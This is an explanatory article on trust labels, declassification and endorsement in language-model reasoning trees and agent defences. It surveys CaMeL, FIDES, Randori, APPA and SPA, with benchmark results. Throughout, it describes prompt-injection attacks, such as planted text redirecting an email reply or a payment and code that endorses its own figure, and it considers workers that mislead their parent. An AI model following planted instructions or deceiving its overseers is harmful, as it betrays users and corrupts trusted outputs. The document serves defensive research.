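# Declassification and endorsement of subanswers in a reasoning tree

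## Reasoning trees, trust labels and the need for exceptions

A reasoning tree is a way of answering a question with a language model. A parent, which may be a program or a model call, splits the question into subquestions and sends each to a worker. A worker is a separate model call with its own context, the text available to the model when it answers. This context contains the subquestion and possibly a document, but nothing from the other workers' contexts. The worker returns a subanswer, and the parent draws a conclusion from the subanswers. A worker can also split its own subquestion and become a parent, so the tree may have many levels. The question at the top is the root.

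Different workers often read different kinds of sources, such as an audited report, a confidential file or a web page that anyone can edit. Information-flow control, a branch of computer security, attaches a label to every piece of data and carries the label wherever the data go. The confidentiality part of the label limits who may learn the data. The integrity part records who may have influenced them, not whether they are true. Strict labels would stop many useful conclusions from leaving the system, so designers allow two deliberate exceptions. Declassification lowers the confidentiality of data, and endorsement raises their integrity.

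### From human workspaces to model workers

The non-profit Ought described such trees in a 2018 talk, under the name "factored cognition", with people doing the work. Each question got a workspace, where one person could reply, take notes or ask sub-questions for other people to answer in their own workspaces. Only questions and answers passed between workspaces, and the suggested time limit for working in one was 15 minutes. These limits were meant to allow supervision, because if no worker can build up hidden knowledge over time, all the reasoning that matters passes through written text that somebody can inspect. Ought called the process essentially identical to "amplification", a proposal by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano in which an agent answers hard questions with the help of calls to itself. Ought planned to record people's steps and train models to imitate them.

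Five years later, *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) used a language model in every role of such a tree. The model first writes a list of subquestions, some with placeholders for the answers to others. It then answers each subquestion that is ready in a fresh context that leaves out the original question. The model fills the placeholders with the finished subanswers, sends out the next batch, and repeats this until it has what it needs. In the last stage, recomposition, the model receives the original question with all the subquestions and subanswers and picks a final answer.

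On 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four datasets, the tree got 81.8% right, against 86.0% for chain of thought, where the model reasons step by step in a single context. The tree was less accurate but more faithful, meaning that its written reasoning better reflected how the model reached its answer. For instance, when the user's message suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by 21.3 points with chain of thought and by 9.2 points with the tree. Workers who never see the suggestion are unlikely to be swayed by it.

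The recomposition prompt contains a trust decision, though. It describes the subanswers as "carefully selected for their correctness and accuracy" and instructs the model to "defer to them on all matters". The only selection that Radhakrishnan and colleagues describe is best-of-five sampling. The model produces five candidates, and the preference model that scored replies during its training picks the best. This selects among the candidates but doesn't check them against a source. The parent therefore accepted the subanswers unchecked, which in information-flow control is an endorsement. The endorsement was unmarked, because no step in the procedure recorded that trust had gone up or why.

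In one of the printed samples, for example, the question was when to watch out for vampires, and one option was that there is no need, as they aren't real. A worker replied that vampires do not exist. A later worker was asked when one should watch out for them given that they do not exist, and replied "During a new moon". The parent chose "in dark places".

Radhakrishnan and colleagues measured this more systematically. They planted a mistake in one step of the reasoning, had the model regenerate the later steps, and asked for the final answer again. The answer changed on 33.6% of questions with the tree and on 9.6% with chain of thought. For their purpose, a higher figure is better because it means the answer depends on the stated reasoning. It is also a rough measure of how exposed the answer is to a bad subanswer. It is not an attack success rate, because the mistakes were ordinary errors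 that no adversary chose, and many were harmless. The researchers judged that somewhat over two-thirds of the corrupted samples contained an error that should have changed the answer. If that share holds for the tree, the parent kept its answer in about half of those cases despite the instruction to defer.

### The four labels and how they combine

*Attacker Control and Impact for Confidentiality and Integrity* (Askarov and Myers, 2011) uses the smallest set of labels that covers both confidentiality and integrity. Data are public (P) or secret (S), and trusted (T) or untrusted (U), which gives four labels: (P,T), (P,U), (S,T) and (S,U).

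An ordering, written ⊑ and read "may flow to", determines where data may go. Public data may flow to a secret place, so P ⊑ S, and trusted data may flow to an untrusted place, so T ⊑ U. One pair may flow to another if each part may flow to the matching part. Data labelled (P,T) can therefore go anywhere, while data labelled (S,U) can go only to secret, untrusted places. Data may not flow between (P,U) and (S,T) in either direction.

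Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic explain in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness* that both orderings rank data by how restricted its use is, with the most restricted at the top, and not by how good or valuable it is. The order of the second pair can therefore look upside down at first, since high integrity is at the bottom of its scale while high confidentiality is at the top of its own. A secret needs more restriction than a public fact to prevent leaks, and an untrusted figure needs more than a trusted one to prevent corruption. Barthe (2026), in *Formalization of Security*, gives the same two orderings as the simplest examples in the field.

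The symmetry between confidentiality and integrity has limits. Marshall (2023), in *Graded Modal Types for Integrity and Confidentiality*, found that simply reversing the order was an unsatisfactory way to track both properties in one type system, and added a separate device for integrity. *Security Properties through the Lens of Modal Logic* (2023) reports that influence and knowledge have different structures, so there is no straightforward way to endorse a party's influence along one particular formula. The four labels and their ordering still hold, but reversing a rule that works for declassification may not produce one that works for endorsement.

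When a computation uses several pieces of data, its result is labelled with the join (⊔) of their labels, which is the least restrictive label to which all of the inputs may flow. The join of (P,U) and (S,T) is (S,U), because the first input is untrusted and the second is secret. The same operation works on richer labels, such as lists of permitted readers. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, which describes labels in working agents, gives the example of an agent that reads one email that only Alex and Priya may see and another that only Alex and Marco may see. The join of the two reader lists is their intersection, so a reply based on both emails may go only to Alex.

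Nobody can tell which parts of a language model's context shaped a given reply, so the join has to cover the whole context. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) defines a small programming language for model agents in which a conversation carries the join of the labels of all messages sent to it. Anything the model produces from that conversation gets at least that label, even if the model didn't use the untrusted or secret messages in it.

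The separate contexts of a reasoning tree help with security as well as supervision. If a single model read every document in one conversation, its context would take on the join of all their labels, and so would every intermediate result after that. In a tree, a worker who reads only a trusted document returns a trusted subanswer, whatever the other workers are reading (leaving aside for now whether the workers themselves deserve trust). Labels can still spread through subquestions, however. If the parent writes an earlier subanswer into a later subquestion, as the placeholder method of Radhakrishnan and colleagues does, the subquestion carries that subanswer's label.

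### A worked example: revenue per employee

Suppose the root question is whether a firm's revenue per employee rose in 2025, and the firm will publish the yes-or-no answer. The parent writes three subquestions before any subanswer comes back, so no information from the subanswers flows down the tree.

| Worker | What it reads | Subanswer | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | the published ratio for 2024 | $200,000 per employee | (P,T) |
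| W2 | an unsigned PDF | 2025 revenue, R | (P,U) |
| W3 | a private ledger | 2025 headcount, N | (S,T) |

The parent divides R by N and compares the result with $200,000. The label of its answer is the join of all three:

(P,T) ⊔ (P,U) ⊔ (S,T) = (P,U) ⊔ (S,T) = (S,U)

The answer is secret and untrusted (S,U), although no single source was both. The firm wants to publish it as a trusted statement, which requires the label public and trusted (P,T). The label system blocks publication because (S,U) may not flow to (P,T).

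### What noninterference demands

The block follows from noninterference, the guarantee that label systems exist to provide, which Barthe credits to Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer. *A Calculus for Flow-Limited Authorization* (2021) covers both secrecy and trust in one condition: public and trusted output cannot depend on secret or untrustworthy information.

The formal definition of noninterference compares two runs of a program. To an observer with label ℓ, two sets of inputs look the same if they agree on every item whose label may flow to ℓ. The program is noninterfering if, whenever two sets of inputs look the same to such an observer, the outputs do too. Because the condition is about pairs of runs, a single run can never show a violation.

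For a trusted public answer, ℓ is (P,T), and the only input whose label may flow there is W1's figure of $200,000. Two runs that agree on this figure must publish the same answer, whatever the PDF and the ledger contain. The revenue tree fails on both counts:

- If R were $50 million, a headcount of 240 would give about $208,000 per employee and a yes, while 260 would give about $192,000 and a no. A secret input changes a public output. Anyone who has the PDF can work backwards from a published yes to a headcount below 250.
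- If N were 250, revenue of $51 million would give a yes and $49 million a no. An untrusted input changes a trusted output, and whoever can edit the PDF can choose the firm's announcement.

A tree could satisfy noninterference by always publishing "yes", or by computing its answer from the 2024 ratio alone. Neither would answer the question.

Influence can also travel without any text being copied. Suppose the parent asks a fourth, public subquestion only when the headcount is above 250. Even if the subquestion's wording is harmless, sending it reveals something about N. Label systems catch this with a program-counter label, the label of everything that influenced which step is now running. Garby and colleagues apply it to a program that sends one more message to a public conversation only if a secret value is true. Their interpreter stops the run at that message. Raising the conversation's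 label to secret instead would not have been enough, because when the value is false the message is never sent and the conversation stays public, which reveals that the value is false.

Models sample their replies, so two runs on identical inputs can differ. Garby and colleagues therefore compare probability distributions over results. For programs that always finish, inputs that look the same to the observer must produce exactly the same distribution of what the observer sees. For programs that might run forever or get stuck on a blocked step, a weaker condition requires a single distribution, with total probability at most one, that gives every outcome at least as much probability as either run does. Some information can then leak through whether the program finishes, but the statistical distance between the two observed distributions is at most the average of the two probabilities of not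 finishing.

They proved this for every program in their language, with machine-checked proofs. A reasoning tree fits into that language fairly naturally, with each worker as a conversation that the program forks from the main one and then clears. The clearing matters because a forked conversation starts with a copy of everything in the original. The theorem itself is not about question decomposition, so this is an application of it.

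### Two exceptions for one answer

Few working systems can satisfy noninterference. For example, a login screen that rejects a wrong password reveals something about the right one. Askarov and Myers call the condition too rigid because many programs that people consider secure need to violate it in limited ways. They cite games, a voting system and web applications that require declassification and endorsement.

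Declassification and endorsement change a value's label but not the value itself. In the language of Myers and colleagues, declassifying an expression returns the same value with a lower label. The operation neither inspects the value nor checks whether releasing it is wise. Endorsement in the language of Garby and colleagues also leaves the value unchanged, taking its integrity from a new label and keeping its old confidentiality. Any justification for the exception has to come from outside the operation, for example from a check that runs first or a rule about who may invoke it.

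The revenue tree needs both operations because each changes only one part of the label. Endorsement alone would take the answer from (S,U) to (S,T), a trusted statement that the firm must keep secret. Declassification alone would take it to (P,U), which the firm could publish only as a claim of doubtful origin. The firm needs these exceptions when it has only the PDF and the ledger. It could avoid them by finding better sources, such as a signed revenue statement and a headcount already on the public record.

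Garby and colleagues also prove that endorsement in their language cannot leak secrets, whatever the attacker puts into the untrusted inputs. Swapping the roles of confidentiality and integrity in the theorem gives the corresponding result that declassification cannot compromise integrity. But the theorem covers relabelling along only one of these properties at a time, so it does not apply to a tree that relabels along both.

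The label arithmetic does not determine where in the tree the exceptions should go, and the choice makes a practical difference. Endorsing W2's subanswer on arrival is better than endorsing the parent's final yes or no, because a person or a program can compare a revenue figure with other evidence. Whoever approved the final answer would be vouching for a single word without seeing the doubtful revenue figure behind it. With W2's subanswer endorsed, the three labels are (P,T), (P,T) and (S,T), and their join is (S,T). Declassification should wait until the end, because lowering the label of W3's subanswer would make the headcount itself public, whereas lowering the label of the final answer releases only the result of one comparison. The tree then has two downgrade points, which are places where a label goes down by decision and not by rule. One is where W2's figure enters the parent, and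 the other is where the answer leaves the root.

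## What happens when an agent system endorses a subanswer

In the revenue example, worker W2 reads an unsigned PDF and returns a revenue figure labelled public and untrusted (P,U). What the parent can do with the figure depends on how the system isolates its workers and where it allows exceptions. LLMbda, the language in which Garby and colleagues proved their noninterference theorem, specifies every step, and its interpreter also runs a working agent.

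### From the worker's reply to the parent's choice

An LLMbda program has one current conversation, and every model reply carries that conversation's label. When the program sends a record or an array, the conversation's label also takes in any labels inside it. The interpreter parses each reply as data or code, and code also runs under the conversation's label.

Two operations, fork and clear, isolate a worker. Fork saves the current conversation, runs part of the program and then restores the saved conversation. Clear empties the conversation and resets its label to the program-counter label. Garby and colleagues combine them in a short function called quarantine, which forks, clears the copy, sends a prompt and returns only the model's reply.

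For W2, the prompt would be the subquestion followed by the text of the PDF. The cleared conversation starts as public and trusted, then becomes (P,U) when the prompt arrives, and the reply gets the same label. When the fork ends, the interpreter discards the PDF, and the parent's conversation has the same messages and label as before.

The parent's program now holds a figure that the parent's model has not read, and the program can go on carrying it. In one of Garby and colleagues' examples, an agent answers an email that contains a prompt injection, an instruction planted in text that the model was only supposed to read. The agent's program asks a quarantined model for the sender's address and puts the answer into the recipient field. The email tool requires a trusted subject and body but accepts an untrusted recipient, so the reply goes out. The planted instruction cannot alter the subject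 or body, but it could still redirect the reply to somebody else.

The system can carry the figure without endorsing it until a step requires trust, as the firm's announcement does, or until the parent's model has to read the figure, which would make the model's whole conversation untrusted. At that point, the remaining option is to endorse the figure.

### The endorse rule

An endorsement in LLMbda takes a target label and a value, and gives the value the label

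pc ⊔ (confidentiality of the value, integrity of the target)

where pc is the program-counter label. Because of the join with pc, the result is never more trusted than the control flow that led to the endorsement.

Garby and colleagues tested the rule on six small programs that call no model. Endorsing an untrusted value with a trusted target made the value trusted. Arithmetic on an endorsed number gave the same result as arithmetic on the original. A string that had failed a trust check passed it after endorsement. A secret password stayed secret even though the target label was public. A target that was not a valid label stopped the program with an error.

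The sixth program matters most for security. It endorses a value inside a branch that depends on untrusted data, and the value remains untrusted. The pc label is untrusted inside such a branch, so its join with the target label is untrusted whatever the target is.

This defeats an obvious attack. LLMbda can run a model's reply as code, so the text of the PDF could get W2 to return a program that endorses its own figure. That program would run under the untrusted label of W2's conversation, so its endorsement would have no effect.

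The rule can also block endorsements in honest programs. A designer might write "if R is between $40 million and $60 million, endorse R". This endorsement has no effect because its condition depends on R, which is untrusted. For the endorsement to work, the designer has to endorse R first, test the endorsed copy, and release it only if it passes, as Garby and colleagues do in a wrapper for small fixed answer sets. The designer also has to make sure that nothing else uses the copy before the test.

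This protection fails if an earlier endorsement has already removed the untrusted label from an attacker's text, because the program-counter label reflects only the labels that remain. Code that a model generates from that text then runs as trusted code, and its own endorsements succeed. Garby and colleagues close this gap with a stricter version of the operation, which tags every value it endorses and stops the run if it receives a value that already has the tag. The parser also rejects generated code that contains the original operation. They have not yet formally defined the property that this secures.

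In a reasoning tree with several levels (an application that Garby and colleagues don't discuss), the stricter version would limit where endorsements can happen. Suppose a middle-level parent endorses W2's figure and then combines it with another untrusted figure. The root cannot endorse the combination, because the combination still carries the tag. The middle-level parent would have to endorse both figures separately or leave both for the root.

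### What the insulated theorem covers

Garby and colleagues prove that endorsement cannot leak secrets, a result they call "insulated" noninterference. The ordinary noninterference condition holds for an observer who ignores integrity and sees everything up to some level of confidentiality. It holds in every program, including programs that endorse and programs that a model writes during the run. The proof assumes nothing about how the parser treats a hostile reply.

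How much protection this gives depends on how the designer divides labels into an integrity part and a confidentiality part. If the designer put everything in the integrity part, endorsement could remove any label and the theorem would guarantee nothing.

The theorem does not protect the integrity of what a program endorses. If an attacker edits the revenue in the PDF and the parent endorses the figure, the firm publishes a false announcement even though the theorem still holds. Plans that contain no endorsement are much safer. Even if a fully compromised model writes such a plan, the plan cannot bypass the label checks in the tools, provided that the developers label every source correctly and put a check on every sensitive tool. But the basic language does not stop a careless planner from endorsing everything.

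### Where agent systems place the exception

In Simon Willison's dual-LLM pattern (2023), a privileged model plans the work and calls the tools but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the text and returns values but has no tools. An instruction planted in the text cannot change which tools the privileged model calls, but it can change the values passed to them. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a payment that follows the user's plan exactly but goes to an account chosen by an attacker. The pattern has no labels, so using the quarantined model's answer in a tool call amounts to an unmarked endorsement.

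CaMeL, by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, keeps the two models and adds labels. The privileged model turns the user's request into code. As the code runs, an interpreter records where each value came from and who may receive it. Each tool has its own policy for which values it accepts, so exceptions are made in these policies. If a payment tool's policy allows an account number from a file, whoever wrote the policy has in effect endorsed that number for the payment. Girrens and Wang note that such policies can express rules that a simple ordering of labels cannot, but security then depends on every policy being correct and complete.

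The Microsoft researchers Costa, Köpf and colleagues describe a planner they built, FIDES, in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025). FIDES is based on an ordinary agent whose planning model reads tool results. Before a result enters the model's context, FIDES compares the result's labels with the context's label. If part of the result would raise the context's label, FIDES stores that part in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model reads the rest directly. It can pass a variable to a tool, or have a quarantined model answer a question about the contents and store the answer in a new variable. It can also inspect a variable, which brings the contents and their label into its context.

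In one of Costa and colleagues' examples, the user asks the agent to check three emails and create a calendar event if one of them asks for a meeting. The planner asks the quarantined model whether any of them does, allows only true or false as the answer, and then inspects it. The answer is still untrusted, but its label also records that it is a true-or-false value, and the policy may allow important actions after the planner has read so little untrusted data. A second query extracts the details of the event into a variable, which goes straight to the calendar tool. The answer's label never changes in this example, and the policy makes the exception when it checks the tool call.

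In Randori, the agent that Garby and colleagues wrote in LLMbda, the planning model writes a program for the whole task before it sees any outside data, and this program specifies which values to endorse. Models rarely write working code at the first attempt. An agent would normally run the code, read the error messages and try again, but messages from a real run can carry untrusted data into the planner's conversation. Randori therefore has the model test its code on mock data first. During these tests, the tool that reads files returns a placeholder, and the tool that sends money does nothing. Only the final program runs on the user's real account.

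The planner's choice of what to endorse is then free of outside influence, but the planner also has to choose without seeing the content. If the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file, the planner endorses whatever account number the file contains. Garby and colleagues justify this on the grounds that the user's instruction delegated trust to the file, not on any check of the number.

*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with two kinds of exception, one of which is for subanswers. The agent can start a child branch to read untrusted data. The child begins with a copy of the parent's transcript and the parent's label, since without the label it could pass on the parent's secrets as public data. (A quarantined LLMbda worker avoids this risk by starting with an empty conversation.) The parent fixes the form of the answer in advance, for example a whole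 number within given limits or a choice from a closed list, and free text is not allowed. A manipulated child can still return a false answer in the right form, so the answer stays untrusted unless the operator has decided beforehand to treat answers from this channel as trusted.

APPA's other exception applies to actions. When a policy blocks a tool call, an authority can approve that call with those exact arguments. The authority may be a fixed rule, a person or another model. The approval doesn't change any labels, and the next call needs its own approval. In a reasoning tree, this would limit the damage from a mistaken approval because it covers only one call, whereas a wrongly endorsed subanswer stays trusted wherever it is used.

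### Relabelling by estimated influence

All of these exceptions need a certifier, the person, program or model whose decision allows the downgrade. Permissive label propagation, which Shoaib Siddiqui and colleagues proposed in 2024, is meant to work without one. Ordinary propagation gives a reply the join of all the labels in the context. According to Costa and colleagues, the permissive method identifies the messages that influenced the reply and has the model generate the reply again from those messages alone. The new reply can then have a less restrictive label.

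Suppose a parent reads five subanswers, one from a web page anyone can edit, and the analysis shows that this one made no difference. The parent answers again from the other four and gets a trusted answer, although nobody has vouched for the page. This is useful when the parent didn't need the untrusted material, but it would not help with W2's figure, which the parent needs to compute the ratio.

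The page may still influence the second answer. The answer doesn't use the page's text, but the decision to leave the page out depended on that text. An attacker who edits the page might change which subanswers the analysis keeps, and through them the final answer. Noninterference forbids this kind of influence too. It would also be harder to review than an explicit endorsement, because an auditor can find the endorsement in the program, while a wrong estimate of influence looks like any other result of the analysis. Kravchenko and colleagues keep ordinary propagation in APPA, but they say that a sound permissive method could supply it with tighter labels.

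### What the exceptions cost and gain

Most of the measurements come from AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in four simulated environments: office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. Attackers plant instructions in the data that the agent's tools return. Utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes, and the attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the attacker achieves their goal.

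Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on all four environments with GPT-4o and averaged the results over five runs. With policy checks off, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With checks on, none succeeded against either, after the researchers reviewed the results by hand and discounted some cases that the benchmark had scored as successes. This result is partly due to the researchers labelling as untrusted every data field that any attack in the benchmark targets.

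The checks reduced the ordinary agent's utility far more than they reduced FIDES's. The ordinary agent fell from 98.8% to 37.5% on the banking tasks and from 93.3% to 20.0% on the Slack tasks, while FIDES fell from 65.0% to 52.5% on banking and from 63.8% to 47.6% on Slack. With checks on, FIDES averaged about 8 percentage points higher than the ordinary agent across the four environments, although it did worse on travel. These figures show the value of hiding untrusted data from the planner. They don't measure endorsement, because Costa and colleagues left out the restricted answer formats that FIDES's exceptions for true-or-false values and short lists depend on.

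Girrens and Wang measured how much utility an agent system loses without endorsement. In SPA, the planner writes one complete plan per request, and a checker follows the labels through the plan before any tool runs. A quarantined model can process untrusted text, but its answer always keeps the labels of its inputs. With gpt-5.4-nano, turning on the label checks cut utility on AgentDojo from 53.0% to 29.0%. The checker rejected about 53% of runs, usually because the plan passed an untrusted tool result to a tool that required more trust.

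The checks improved security only slightly, since just four of 949 attacks succeeded without them and none succeeded with them. Girrens and Wang found a similar result on their extension of the benchmark, where an agent keeps results from one request to the next. Utility fell there from 62.5% to 35.3%, and attack success fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They suggest endorsement after an explicit check as one way to recover the lost utility.

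Garby and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of endorsement. They ran Randori on AgentDojo's banking environment, which pairs each of 16 user tasks with nine attacks. They did every run three times with each of three models, which gave 1,296 attacked runs. They also ran Randori without endorsement on two of the models and reran CaMeL with its policy checks off and on. Some of CaMeL's attacked runs did not finish, so its totals are lower.

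| System | Model | Tasks completed, no attack | Utility under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 | 65% | 2 of 432 |
| Randori | Qwen3.7-plus | 36 of 48 | 63% | 0 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 | 60% | 0 of 432 |
| Randori, no endorsement | Qwen3.7-plus | 30 of 48 | 60% | 0 of 432 |
| Randori, no endorsement | MiMo-v2.5 | 26 of 48 | 56% | 0 of 432 |
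| CaMeL, checks off | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 71% | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, checks off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 72% | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, checks on | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 30% | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, checks on | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 42% | 0 of 357 |

CaMeL's policy checks roughly halved its utility, whereas Randori, whose label checks are always on, did about as well as CaMeL did with its checks off. Endorsement explains only part of Randori's advantage over CaMeL with checks on. With MiMo-v2.5, Randori completed 13 more tasks, but it lost only five of those when Garby and colleagues removed endorsement. Part of the remaining difference is probably because Randori implements only some of CaMeL's policies, and in a less strict form.

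The gain from endorsement is also uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals on the runs without attacks extend about 19 to 27 points either side, so a difference of five or six tasks out of 48 could be noise. There is still good reason to expect some gain, because in three of the 16 tasks, the agent must read a file and act on it, and without endorsement, a tool that requires trusted input will not run.

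Both successful attacks on Randori exploited an endorsement. The user had asked the agent to read a text file and make the payment it described, and the planner had endorsed whatever the file contained. The attacker had replaced the contents with a different payment request. Without endorsement, the label checks block this attack, but they also block the legitimate version of the task. Garby and colleagues consider such cases out of scope for label-based defences because only the meaning of the text distinguishes the attacker's request from a real bill. The same case arose with CaMeL, whose threat model excludes it.

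The low number of successful attacks is weak evidence about labels. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needs tool calls that a plan for the user's task would never contain, so planning before reading the data is generally enough to stop it. Even with its policy checks off, CaMeL let through only five attacks in 622 completed runs. Kravchenko and colleagues left AgentDojo out of their evaluation partly because leading models now resist its planted instructions without any defence. They also object that its tasks typically end after one goal, so the benchmark cannot show whether an agent that has read untrusted data can still do useful work afterwards.

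They wrote their own benchmark, Bench-Corp, to test this. It has 20 longer office scenarios, with requirements such as approval by several people or steps in a set order. They ran APPA on it with GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash. APPA completed 88% to 90% of the 200 runs with each model, and no attacks succeeded in 600 runs. With permissive settings, agents completed 90.0% to 92.5% of comparison runs, but attacks succeeded in 30.0% to 39.5%.

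Kravchenko and colleagues then removed APPA's exceptions one at a time, using GPT-5.6 Luna. When a policy blocks a call, APPA normally tells the agent which permitted routes remain, such as asking an authority for a ruling. Completion fell from 88% to 35.0% without this information, and to 56.5% without child branches. No attack succeeded in either case, so in these scenarios blocking was enough for security, and the exceptions increased how much work got done. The size of the increase may differ in other settings, because the same team designed the scenarios, the policies and the permitted routes.

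## Who may certify a subanswer

The agent systems described so far let policy writers, planning models or operators grant exceptions. Computer security had rules about who should hold this power long before language models could act as agents. Those rules concern users, programs and office staff, so applying them to a reasoning tree means extending them to a kind of worker their designers did not consider.

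### The owner's permission

Myers and Liskov (1997), in *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control*, designed labels for systems whose users trust neither each other nor all the code that handles their data. Every restriction in their model has a principal as its owner. A principal can be a user, a group, a process or any other party with its own security interests. It can delegate its authority to another principal, which can then "act for" it. Delegation is transitive, so if A can act for B and B can act for C, then A can act for C.

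Chong and Myers, in *Decentralized Robustness*, write the restrictions as two kinds of policy:

- A reader policy, o → r₁, …, rₙ, means that the owner o lets the principals r₁ to rₙ read the data.
- A writer policy, o ← w₁, …, wₙ, means that, according to o, only o and the principals w₁ to wₙ could have influenced the data.

In both cases, anyone who can act for the owner or for a listed principal counts as well.

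Only a policy's owner, or someone acting for the owner, may relax the policy. Permission to read the data does not include permission to release it. Myers and Liskov later present this in *Protecting Privacy Using the Decentralized Label Model* as an improvement on multilevel security systems, because users can declassify data without a central authority.

Data can carry several policies at once. Suppose the headcount in the firm's private ledger came from a payroll company, which attached its own reader policy. The yes-or-no answer about revenue per employee depends on the headcount, so it inherits both policies. The firm may drop only its own policy, so it cannot publish the answer until the payroll company agrees too.

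Endorsement is also relative to the party that makes it. Under Chong and Myers's definitions, a principal gives weight to a writer policy only if the policy's owner can act for that principal. If the firm endorses W2's revenue figure, the figure becomes trusted for the firm and for anyone the firm can act for. An outside investor must still assume that anyone could have influenced it. The four simple labels do not show this, because "trusted" does not specify by whom.

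### Joint and alternative authority

The owner's rule depends on a record of who may act for whom. Arden, Liu and Myers (2015) point out in *Flow-Limited Authorization* that a weakness in this record can undo the labels' guarantees. A badly controlled flow of information can also affect how principals delegate authority.

Their model therefore uses one set for both labels and principals. Eilers, Matache and Rehman (2019), in *Security-Typed Languages*, give the notation in their notes on a lecture by Myers. Each principal p has an integrity part, p←, and a confidentiality part, p→. The principal p ∧ q ("p and q") has the powers of both, while p ∨ q ("p or q") has no more power than either one alone. The trust ordering, written ⪰, is

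p ∧ q ⪰ p ⪰ p ∨ q

In a reasoning tree, this ordering distinguishes combining subanswers from confirming them. If A supplies the revenue and B supplies the headcount, the ratio has the integrity of A ∨ B, because either could have corrupted it alone. If A and B have each vouched for the whole ratio, it can have the integrity of A ∧ B, because a false ratio would get through only if both failed. Computation alone only moves data down the ordering, so moving it up requires an endorsement.

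A worker's answer needs endorsement before it can grant authority to anyone. *A Calculus for Flow-Limited Authorization* warns that attackers may influence the computation that decides who has authority. Suppose the parent asks a worker whether the signature on a document belongs to the firm's auditor, then accepts every figure in the document because the worker says yes. The worker has in effect chosen who certifies the figures.

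### Certified procedures

David Clark and David Wilson's 1987 model of commercial security divides data into constrained items, which the system keeps valid, and unconstrained items, such as what a clerk types in. Only certified procedures may change constrained items. A procedure that takes unconstrained input must either turn any input into a valid constrained item or reject it. The person who certifies a procedure may not run it, so nobody can approve a faulty procedure and then exploit the fault.

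*Commercial Security* explains that staff can also check commercial data against things outside the computer, by counting the stock and money and comparing them with the records. In the revenue tree, a certified procedure might compare the figure from the PDF with the firm's bank receipts before accepting it.

In Myers and Liskov's model, an owner decides about a particular piece of data. Clark and Wilson's certifier approves a procedure in advance, and everything that passes through it becomes trusted without another decision. This is less work for a tree with thousands of subanswers, but a fault in the procedure affects all of them. Randori would not satisfy the separation rule, because the same planning model writes the program that endorses data and is the only party to approve that program.

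### What, where and when

Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Declassification*, sort the rules for releasing information by what is released, who controls the release, where in the system it happens and when. For the revenue tree, a full policy might let the firm (who) release the yes-or-no answer but not the headcount (what), only at the root (where) and after the board has approved the accounts (when).

Sabelfeld and Sands place the decentralized label model under "who". Flow-limited authorization, which came later, also belongs there, although it covers who may change the record of authority too. They do not discuss Clark and Wilson's rules, which fall under several dimensions. Allowing exceptions only in certified procedures is a "where" rule, barring the certifier from running those procedures is a "who" rule, and requiring valid output is partly a "what" rule.

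A rule that restricts one dimension of declassification can fail because another is unrestricted. Sabelfeld and Sands describe a policy that lets a shop log up to four digits of a credit card number with each purchase. If an attacker can choose which digits are logged, a few purchases reveal the whole number. The revenue tree would have the same weakness if its policy allowed one yes-or-no answer per question and an outsider could choose the figure used for comparison. The outsider could repeat the question with different figures until they had worked out the headcount.

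Sabelfeld and Sands suggest that the same dimensions apply to endorsement. For example, trusting a document only after verifying its digital signature is a "when" rule. For the "who" dimension, they propose that untrusted data should not influence the decision to endorse. This condition rules out some certifiers that would otherwise be natural choices in a tree.

### Treating the worker as a principal

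Label-based agent systems generally track where data came from and trust the model. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, assume that the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy and that only outside data sources may be hostile. They exclude hallucinations and misunderstandings that occur without an attack. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RTBAS*, likewise start from labels on user messages and tool results, and the model adds nothing to the label of its reply.

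Research on scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot easily check, may start with less trust in the workers. A worker might misread a sound document or deliberately mislead its parent. The labels in the revenue example don't account for either possibility. W1's subanswer counts as trusted because the published ratio is trusted, even though W1 could have returned a different number.

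Chong and Myers's writer policies can express the doubt if each worker is a principal and is listed as a possible writer of its own subanswer. Chong and Myers do not discuss model workers, so the labels below apply their definitions to a new case.

| Subanswer | The firm's writer policy | Label if the firm trusts the workers | Label if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| W1: ratio for 2024 | Firm ← W1 | (P,T) | (P,U) |
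| W2: revenue | Firm ← W2, anyone | (P,U) | (P,U) |
| W3: headcount | Firm ← W3 | (S,T) | (S,U) |

The parent's answer is (S,U) whether or not the firm trusts its workers. If it does trust them, it can raise the answer to (S,T) by endorsing only W2's figure. Otherwise, it has to endorse all three subanswers, because those from W1 and W3 also keep the answer untrusted. When the parent is a model call as well, the firm also has to endorse the parent's conclusion.

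In the decentralized label model, trusting a worker in this way means letting it act for the firm. Under the policy Firm ← W1, the possible writers are everyone who can act for the firm or for W1. If W1 can act for the firm, so can anyone who can act for W1, and the possible writers are then only those who can act for the firm. W1's subanswer is therefore as trusted as one from the firm. Agent systems that trust their model delegate authority to it in the same way, but don't record the delegation.

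The delegation is also broader than the firm needs. A worker that can act for the firm can relax the firm's reader policies, so W3 could declassify the ledger. Flow-limited authorization separates the two parts of a principal's authority, so the firm could trust W3 to report the headcount without giving it the power to release the figure.

### The candidates in a tree

A reasoning tree offers six kinds of certifier. The last column of the table applies the classical rules to each.

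| Certifier | What it has in view | What could influence it | Do the classical rules allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worker | the subquestion and the source | the source's author, the worker's own faults | Not for its own subanswer, unless the owner delegates authority to it |
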